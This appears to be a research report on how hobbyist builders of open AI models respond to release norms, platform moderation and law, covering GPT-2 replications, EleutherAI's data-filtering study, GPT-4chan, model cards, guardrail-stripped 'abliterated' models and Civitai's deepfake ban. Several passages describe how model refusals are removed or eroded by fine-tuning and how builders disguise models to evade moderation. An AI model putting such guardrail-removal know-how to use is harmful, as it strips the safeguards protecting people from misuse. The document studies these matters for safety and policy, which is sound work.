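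Leahy emailed OpenAI and by the next day was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy took the risks more seriously after the call, and liked the people he had spoken to, but he still leaned towards publishing.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a superintelligence safety group that Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris said that publishing this model would probably do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous models would one day need time to make them safe. He argued that they would be more likely to take that time if other researchers respected a decision to wait, and that a famous case of someone ignoring OpenAI's caution could weaken that norm. Leahy agreed immediately and kept the model private. He said that the existing norm was to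 publish everything or be mocked, and that he had been "part of the problem".

He gave up less by withholding the model than it might seem. His post had already attracted a lot of attention, so he got much of the recognition without publishing the model. The model was also much worse than he had believed. He reported in *Addendum* that it scored 43.79 on a standard measure of text-prediction error, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. He thought the faults were easy to fix and said that the model's quality did not affect his main argument. He had also already published his code and a smaller model, though even that was slightly larger than any version OpenAI had released by then.

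### Two other students publish

Gokaslan and Cohen, who were at Brown University, published their copy in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if the model was hard to reproduce. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced it, so many others could too. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help people defend against misuse.

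OpenAI had little chance to persuade the students. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not contact the policy team that had spoken to Leahy. Like Leahy, they used free computing power from Google. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. He told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to use its chips and publish papers about the results. Google could have made its help conditional on a delay, but seems to have asked only for a quiet release.

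The students were right that copying GPT-2 was feasible. They estimated the cost at $50,000, and Gokaslan later said that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. By 2024 the cost had fallen to around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). But in 2019 a ready-made model still saved a spammer money and work. The argument about detection is weaker, because the University of Washington team had shown that researchers could get a model by email even if it wasn't public.

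An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the copies also contributed to the decision to publish the largest model in November, which shortened OpenAI's delay. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because people with bad intentions had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a comparable model. The delay probably prevented little harm, since Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but saw no significant attempts at it. The best argument for waiting is therefore Shlegeris's argument about norms, which depends on whether later developers behaved differently.

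The norm was hard to keep even when the developer wanted a delay. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them 12 days later.

### EleutherAI decides to publish

About a year after he withheld his copy of GPT-2, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI to make an open version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. According to the group's own account, *EleutherAI* (2022), its early members were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Biderman, who leads the organisation, wrote in a statement for the US Senate that its founders felt OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the limits and biases of such models.

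In a 2021 post on EleutherAI's blog, Leahy defended the decision to publish in response to concerns about misuse (InfoQ, 2021). He gave three main reasons. First, some safety research requires access to a large model's parameters, which most researchers outside big companies did not have. Second, he argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that making a familiar kind of model bigger was enough. Third, he argued that online deception was a much wider problem, and that restricting language models would not solve it any more than banning Photoshop would have solved the problem of faked pictures.

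The 99% figure is a guess, and the argument behind it applies better to governments and wealthy criminal groups than to people who need a free, ready-made model.

This position is hard to reconcile with Leahy's decision in 2019, though the cases differed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-2 in stages, so waiting for the full model meant a delay of a few months, but it gave no date for publishing GPT-3's parameters. People had also been using GPT-3 for about a year, which EleutherAI took as evidence that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. But Leahy now also appealed to inevitability, telling VentureBeat that convincing digital content was getting cheaper and that the trend would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

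The group did rule out publishing a model of "truly unprecedented" size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 900 times the size of Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in late 2026, so the example did not restrict anything volunteers could build. Size is also a poor guide to danger, since small models can now do things that once required much larger ones.

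### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It develops safeguards for open-weight models. In its best-known work on these safeguards, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse.

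In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

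The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well on unrelated tasks.

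Then the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined giving the model such information with training it further. The models were also fairly small and weak for their time, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

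Few hobbyists could do this themselves, because they rarely train a model from scratch and the filtering alone took a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia chips. But they would benefit if the company behind their base model did it. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a filtered model to write poetry, the new version would lack the same knowledge without any extra work. Removing its refusals would not restore that knowledge. Filtering would do much less to prevent harassment, which requires no specialist knowledge.

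### GPT-4chan and public condemnation

EleutherAI's releases included the model GPT-J. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI YouTuber and then chief technology officer of DeepJudge, fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted over 30,000 messages on the board without revealing that they were bots. He also published the model on Hugging Face.

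Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI researcher, wrote that the experiment "would never pass a human research #ethics board", as The Next Web reported. She proposed that people who wanted the model should register and describe their research, as researchers do for some medical datasets. Andrey Kurenkov, an editor of two AI publications, asked whether Kilcher had released the model "to cause drama", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

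Kilcher replied that 4chan was already so toxic that the bots had done no harm. In a discussion on Hugging Face, he asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" did not. This is a fair question about publishing the model, but it is not a response to the complaint that he had experimented on people without their consent.

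Hugging Face first left the model up because Kilcher's model card and video clearly warned about its problems, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. It disabled only the tool that let visitors try the model on its web page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought researchers could learn from the model. On 7 June the company rushed out a way to restrict access, Fortune (2022) reported. Delangue said the company would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher from running the bots if he had asked. Hugging Face decided to block downloads indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

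On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the model, and hundreds of people signed it, according to The Gradient (2022). AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reported that the signatories came from universities and from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, so they objected mainly to the secret posting. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the signatories for ganging up on a single independent researcher.

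Kilcher could no longer distribute the model through Hugging Face, but he kept working on open AI after the condemnation. By the following spring he was one of the leaders of OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers helped write and rate conversations for training an open chatbot. The episode may have deterred other people from doing something similar, but there would be no record of plans they quietly abandoned.

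### What model cards leave out

Kilcher's warnings show that a reckless experiment can have a candid model card, but most cards are less candid. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most had a section on training, but fewer than a fifth had one on limitations, and fewer than a fifth had one on evaluation. Cards were still uneven in 2026, even for the most downloaded models.

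The newest survey suggests that lack of time is the main reason. In April and May 2026 Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. About 40 of them rated how often various obstacles got in the way:

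| Obstacle to complete documentation | Always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detail | 28.2% |
| Unsure what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for the model | 15.4% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |

Few publishers objected to documentation in principle. Those who saw little demand for it may have misjudged their users, 31.6% of whom listed incomplete or unclear documentation among their three main concerns. More users (42.1%) worried that a model would not perform as claimed, and only 20% listed hidden biases. User demand is therefore likely to lead publishers to improve their performance figures before their warnings about misuse.

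Publishers and users also disagreed about where information belongs. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in a file called README, while users most often expected them in the model card (37.7%). On Hugging Face the README file is the model card, so some of this disagreement may be over what to call the same file.

When asked which changes would help most, publishers preferred standard model names, compulsory version numbers and a diagram of each model's ancestry. Most of these would make models easier to release and manage. Users also wanted standard names, but they preferred a compulsory model card template and a rule that publishers must disclose which models they built on, both of which would give publishers more to write. One user pointed out that Hugging Face already had a template and that "enforcing it is a small step". Complying would be a larger step for people who publish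 for fun, as it was for software volunteers when companies asked them to take on security chores.

The survey is at best a rough guide to hobbyists. The researchers could invite only people with a public email address, and about 7% of the publishers they invited took part. More than half of the publishers who took part were researchers. Hobbyists without deadlines may leave a card unfinished for other reasons, such as boredom.

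### Do builders test what they change?

A builder can also weaken a model's guardrails unintentionally through ordinary fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers that was not meant to be harmful. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cite this work in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

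A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write radio plays would probably not notice this loss, because she would test the model by asking for radio plays. But she could detect a loss of this size quickly. If her model complies with 16% of harmful requests, trying 18 of them gives her about a 96% chance of seeing it comply at least once. If it complies with only 1%, she needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance. A quick check would therefore probably catch a serious accident, but finding rarer failures takes repetitive work that volunteers tend to avoid.

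Little is known about how many builders run even the quick check. Two of the 19 image-model makers Kang and colleagues interviewed tested other people's models before building on them. In the 2026 survey, 60% of publishers relied on labels and model cards to verify a base model, while 24% inspected it directly. Those checks establish where a model came from and may not include harmful prompts.

Publishers seem more willing to test once they know about a specific problem. Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers what they would do if a model they had built on turned out to have a bias or security flaw, and a common answer was to test their own model. So when someone finds a flaw in a base model, a hosting platform could alert everyone who has published a derivative, though the alert would reach only builders who had named their base model.

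### What could make precautions more common?

Private persuasion has the clearest success, because Leahy said what he planned to do, heard an argument against it and changed course. But he had invited objections and set a date, which gave people time to respond. Kilcher did neither with Hugging Face, and nobody answered Gokaslan and Cohen's emails. A company could easily reply to everyone who writes to say they are copying its model. But personal conversations can't reach the many thousands of people who upload derivatives, and we can't tell from Leahy's account alone whether Shlegeris would have convinced him without Clark's earlier call.

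Hugging Face already offers an optional template for model cards, but builders often leave out the sections on limits. Weixin Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. If fuller cards attract users, builders who want recognition have a reason to write them. But the researchers wrote these cards themselves, so the study does not show whether builders would do the work. It also does not show whether any increase in downloads came from the warnings or from clearer instructions.

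**Automatic checks** address the lack of time more directly. A platform could run a few hundred harmful prompts on each derivative that reaches a certain number of downloads and add the results to its model card. This would help the radio-play hobbyist, who does not know that her model has changed. But if someone removed the guardrails on purpose, a published score showing that the model almost never refuses would advertise it. Sending the results only to the builder would avoid this, but users would not see them.

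A **question at upload** would take even less effort. Hugging Face could ask whether the builder has compared the new model's refusals with those of its parent, and offer to run the test. People in a hurry might tick "yes" without having done so. Hugging Face could check whether the question works by showing it to a random half of uploaders and then testing both groups' models. If the group that saw the question filled in more model cards but its models had lost their guardrails just as often, the question would have changed only the documentation.

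## What do builders do when platforms and laws impose restrictions?

Hosting platforms and legislatures can also restrict models outright. A builder whose model is restricted can comply, relabel the model so that it seems to comply, lobby for a different rule, move to another site or stop making that kind of model. Researchers have counted models before and after some restrictions, but they have rarely followed the builders. Their counts also cover everyone who uploads, not only hobbyists.

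### How platforms judge a model

Websites have moderated pictures and posts for decades, but models are harder to judge. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but can't do the same with a model file, which is a very long list of numbers. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a model as both content, because it can reproduce text or pictures from its training data, and a tool, because people can use it in ways its builder never thought of.

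A moderator could judge a model by what its builder intended, by what people have done with it, or by what they are likely to do given its abilities. Intention is the easiest to check because builders usually describe a model's purpose in its title or model card, but builders can easily disguise it by rewriting the description without changing the model. Misuse mostly happens on private computers, where the platform can't see it. Judging likely use takes testing and foresight, and it could lead a moderator to treat a novelist who removed a model's refusals in order to write crime scenes the same as someone who removed them to write malware.

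Hugging Face worked out its rules as cases came up. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, said little about what people could upload. When GPT-4chan caused an uproar in 2022, the company had no content policy that applied to the model. That August it published rules for comments but only asked for public feedback on how to treat models. In June 2023 it issued a list of restricted content that covers both models and comments.

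Gorwa and Veale point out that the list mixes different tests. Some entries depend on what someone created a model for, some on how people use it, and some on whether it "promotes" something harmful, which could refer to its purpose or its use. This mix lets staff deal with cases nobody foresaw, but a builder who wants to comply may struggle to tell in advance whether she is allowed to upload her model.

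A platform can also restrict a model without deleting it. On Hugging Face, an access gate requires people to accept conditions or ask for the uploader's permission before downloading the files. This may deter casual visitors while still letting researchers get the model. But if the uploader decides who gets access, how strict the gate is depends on the uploader.

### Civitai bans models of real people

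Until 2025, Civitai let people upload models of real people without their consent, as long as the example pictures on the model's page were not suggestive. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models with the site's "Celebrity" tag by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads between them. Nearly 2,400 of the models dated from that December alone. One person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of training on a good home computer.

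The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half uploaded only one, while a single account uploaded 975. Users tipped the makers roughly $1,500 in total, about 53 cents per account, so tips were not much of an incentive. Many of the makers were probably hobbyists, though some may have earned money elsewhere.

Civitai had already managed to keep some models out. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing another five to ten a month. But in *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) later classified 1,105 models across eight sites as advertising sexual content involving minors, a category not limited to photorealistic pictures.

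Civitai came under several outside pressures at about the same time in 2025. It tightened its content-safety requirements on 23 April, and in May it banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, became law on 19 May. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream payment processor withdrew.

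A payment company can cut off a platform's income, but it can't do the same to someone who publishes models for free. The platform therefore passes the payment company's demands on to builders who have never dealt with that company. Builders who already distrust large companies may resent this more than a rule the platform made for its own reasons.

In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom rather than comply with the Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content. The block applied regardless of what people made, so a hobbyist in Leeds who had published an adapter for making railway posters would have lost access to its page. There seems to be no study of what British builders did next.

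### Where the banned models went

In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose policy requires the consent of the people depicted. Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 deepfake models there at the end of 2024, but they searched for only two families of models. The 5,000 re-uploads equal about a seventh of the number of "Celebrity" models they had counted on Civitai. Other models may have gone elsewhere, and the people who re-uploaded the models may not have made them.

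Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for image models advertised for uses that at least one major site bans or restricts, such as sexual content, gore or copying a company's characters. They then used a language model to sort the results based on their descriptions. By the end of May 2026 they had 23,947 models, counting different versions and copies separately. In a check, the sorting matched human judgement 90% of the time.

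The researchers found a surge in copying from Civitai to an archive of models from other sites on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of platform, but a few collectors may have done the copying. The archived files that the researchers traced had been uploaded by 424 accounts, while the whole dataset included 7,372 developers. Some users now keep copies where the original platform cannot remove them, and 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available.

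On Civitai itself, people uploaded 451 new models of the kinds the researchers were tracking in April 2025, and 446 in May. The similar totals don't mean that builders ignored the new rules, because the largest group in the study was models for sexualised poses and clothing, which Civitai's policy did not restrict. The ban on real people also came late in May, so it could hardly have affected that month's total.

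Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count of "Celebrity" models with the same method after the ban. Wang and colleagues classified only 935 models as depicting real people, but their keyword search would have missed many models whose descriptions gave only a person's name. A later version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that a May 2026 search for terms associated with abusive images found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which appear in the names of many harmless models. The ban may have greatly reduced the number of models depicting real people on Civitai, but there is no way to tell from these figures.

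### Hugging Face and models without guardrails

In 2026 Hugging Face faced similar complaints. In June, Transformer reported that the site hosted tools for making fake nude pictures of senior US political figures. In July, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) covered a broader investigation. According to the article's summary, researchers found that most of the site's models would generate nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. This presumably means most of the models they tested, since many of the roughly 3 million models on the site don't make pictures.

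Hugging Face's rules have banned sexual content made without the subject's consent since at least 2023. But the site relies heavily on users to report violations, and the woman depicted may not know the model exists.

Also in July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", Stokel-Walker reports. That is about 0.2% of the site's models, but the count includes only those whose makers advertised the missing guardrails. The site's content policy bans models designed to break into computers or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that helps with hacking only because it no longer refuses anything.

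In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM 5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model but left up others whose makers promoted them for cyberattacks.

The maker of the removed model still had several others on the site, including another version of GLM 5.3 without guardrails. That version's name didn't mention hacking, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. If the two versions were much alike, the removal changed what the maker could advertise more than what people could download. The maker may not have relabelled anything, because the second version could have been there all along. A rule about labels still has some value, because it makes a hacking model harder to find for people who don't already know which one to choose.

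Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face does not seem to have changed any of this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulators still had to clear the purchase, although Stokel-Walker writes as though it had already happened. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) had given the same first-half 2027 target in September. When he announced the deal, Huang promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder". He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but announced no new content rules. A larger owner may worry more about scandals, though Nvidia also sells the chips on which many people run open models.

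### What the law asks of a hobbyist

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places very few requirements on most hobbyists. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless its rules on prohibited practices, high-risk uses or transparency apply. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A developer who publishes one openly and free of charge can skip much of the required documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The documentation exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

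Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties for the modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said this should happen only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the builder can't find out how much the original used, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need more than ten years of non-stop training to reach it. An adapter that takes 15 minutes to train on such a card uses about 1/370,000 of that amount.

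This threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork. But removing a model's refusals also takes very little computing power, so the threshold doesn't cover one of the changes that matter most for safety.

The EU does not put much pressure on hosting sites either. Gorwa and Veale note that the AI Act treats these sites as neither developers nor users of models. The strictest parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Gorwa and Veale also find it unclear when uploading a model designed for a particular purpose counts as putting it into service, which can trigger the AI Act's stricter rules.

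Criminal law is a more serious concern for an individual. In the UK, the law on child abuse images covers computer-made pictures that look like photographs, and data that someone could convert into one. Gorwa and Veale think a generative model would meet this definition in some circumstances. A bill that the UK government introduced in 2025 would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child abuse images.

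The laws on sexual deepfakes of adults mostly concern images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans publishing such images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim complains. A UK law passed in 2025 also makes it a crime in England and Wales to create one without consent. But someone who uploads an AI model of a real woman, with no sexual example pictures, may not have created or published an illegal image. Gorwa and Veale ask when the law should treat a model as equivalent to the images it can make. That point might be when the maker includes a prompt that produces an illegal image, or as soon as the model can produce one. This leaves a lot of doubt for hobbyists who want to stay within the law.

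### How common is each response?

No study seems to have followed a group of builders through a restriction to see what each of them did. The closest evidence is indirect, and the figures for relabelling and moving come from Wang and colleagues:

| Response | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The deepfake project's leader adopted a code of conduct, partly to get rid of GitHub's login page | One project, whose leaders already cared about ethics |
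| Relabel | 66 of 23,947 models had disguised words in their names | The search would miss a good disguise |
| Lobby | Groups with volunteer roots campaigned over the AI Act | No count of individual builders |
| Move elsewhere | 8.7% of models had a link to the same model on another site | Makers may use several sites for publicity |
| Stop | No direct evidence | People who stop rarely announce it |

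Relabelling is probably more common than the 66 names suggest, because a builder can hint at a model's purpose without using a word that a filter would catch. Hawkins and colleagues found 130 FLUX-based models that depicted women who appear in adult content. None had an explicitly sexual term in its name, though many hinted at one. The researchers suspect that some makers disguise their models' purpose to stay within a site's rules.

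A few builders have used moderation to defend their claim to their own work. Four developers put a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases in the model cards of 12 models. They described it as protection against theft, since they could search for the phrases to find unauthorised copies. Strict sites might also remove a copy that contained them. Similarly, the image-model makers whom Kang and colleagues interviewed cared more about copying than about the platform's safety rules.

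**Lobbying** has been easier for organisations than for individuals. In July 2023 EleutherAI and LAION, which both began as volunteer groups, joined GitHub, Hugging Face and others in asking EU lawmakers to ease requirements for open-source developers. The final AI Act includes an open-source exemption that the Commission's original draft lacked, though companies and governments had also pressed for changes. Individual builders mostly seem to object on discussion pages. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, for example, an anonymous user complained that "a model is a tool".

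Sites seem to move models more often than builders do. For 8.7% of the models, the builder had linked to another site, while 40.8% were copies that a site had made for its own collection. A model can therefore spread to a site with weaker rules without its builder doing anything, and other sites may still offer it after the builder deletes it.

Some builders have a stronger reason than others to move. Wang and colleagues found 668 models, spread across three sites, that linked to the same commission service, which had completed 914 orders. Whoever runs that service would lose income by stopping. Someone who made one "Celebrity" model out of curiosity would lose very little, and half of the accounts in the 2024 data had uploaded only one. If casual makers tend to stop and prolific ones tend to move, a ban could remove a large share of the makers but a much smaller share of the models.

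Researchers could test this with data they already have by checking which of the 2,804 accounts from 2024 still upload other kinds of models to Civitai, which have reappeared elsewhere under the same name, and which appear to have stopped uploading. This would overcount the people who stopped, because some would use a new name to avoid detection.

### Does a ban help if the models just move?

The best evidence on displacement concerns people who post and request sexual deepfakes, not people who build models. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later one of the largest deepfake pornography sites shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a combination of other pornographic sections on the same site, whose activity had closely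 matched that of the deepfake section before the vote. If the law and the shutdown had deterred people, activity in the deepfake section should have fallen below the comparison after the vote.

After one site closed, activity on three others rose in most cases. The deepfake section of the first received 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and had 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of the second received 103 more posts a week, while two other sections there showed no significant change. A request board on the third received 3,294 more posts a week. Former users of the closed site cannot account for all of this increase, because each of the three sites had more activity in less than a year than the closed site had in seven years.

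The study is weaker evidence about what enforcement could achieve. The increase on the first site began before the vote, perhaps because of a UK deadline in March, and the researchers could not separate the law's effect from the shutdown's. They found no sign that the three sites were removing deepfakes. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the study measured people's reaction to a threat more than to actual removals. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier research on banned online communities. Some bans reduced activity on the original platform, while other communities carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places.

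A model builder who moves may also lose an audience, which probably matters more to someone who builds for recognition than to an ideological builder. Archived models in Wang and colleagues' data had more downloads on average than those on Civitai, but this doesn't show how much reach a banned model loses. A few very popular models can dominate an average, and the archive may have copied the download counts along with the models.

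Users also lose convenience, which may matter more for preventing harm. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the request board and found that 86% asked someone else to make a sexual deepfake. The victims were mostly private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. People who ask strangers to make these pictures probably lack the skill or patience to do it themselves, so an extra obstacle might stop them. But on the request board, other people would do it for them. Two commercial services lower the barrier further by letting customers run 3,930 of the models Wang and colleagues identified, with no download required.

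An invented example shows why the kind of model matters. Suppose that 1,000 people a month download a general image model with no filters, and 30 of them want to harm someone. Twenty of the 30 are determined enough to follow the model anywhere. If the platform removes it, suppose that only a tenth of everyone else looks for it on another site:

| Downloaders | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
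| Harmless | 970 | 97 |
| Harmful but easily put off | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful and determined | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 118 |

Total downloads fall by 88%, but harmful downloads fall by only 30%, from 30 to 21. The platform has prevented nine harmful downloads and 873 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and how easily harmless users can find a substitute.

The case for removal is much stronger for a model trained to show one real woman naked, because removal inconveniences almost no harmless users and preventing even a few downloads helps her. For a language model without guardrails, an access gate may be a better compromise than removal, because a crime novelist can still get access by filling in a form, which would deter some of the less determined people seeking to misuse the model.
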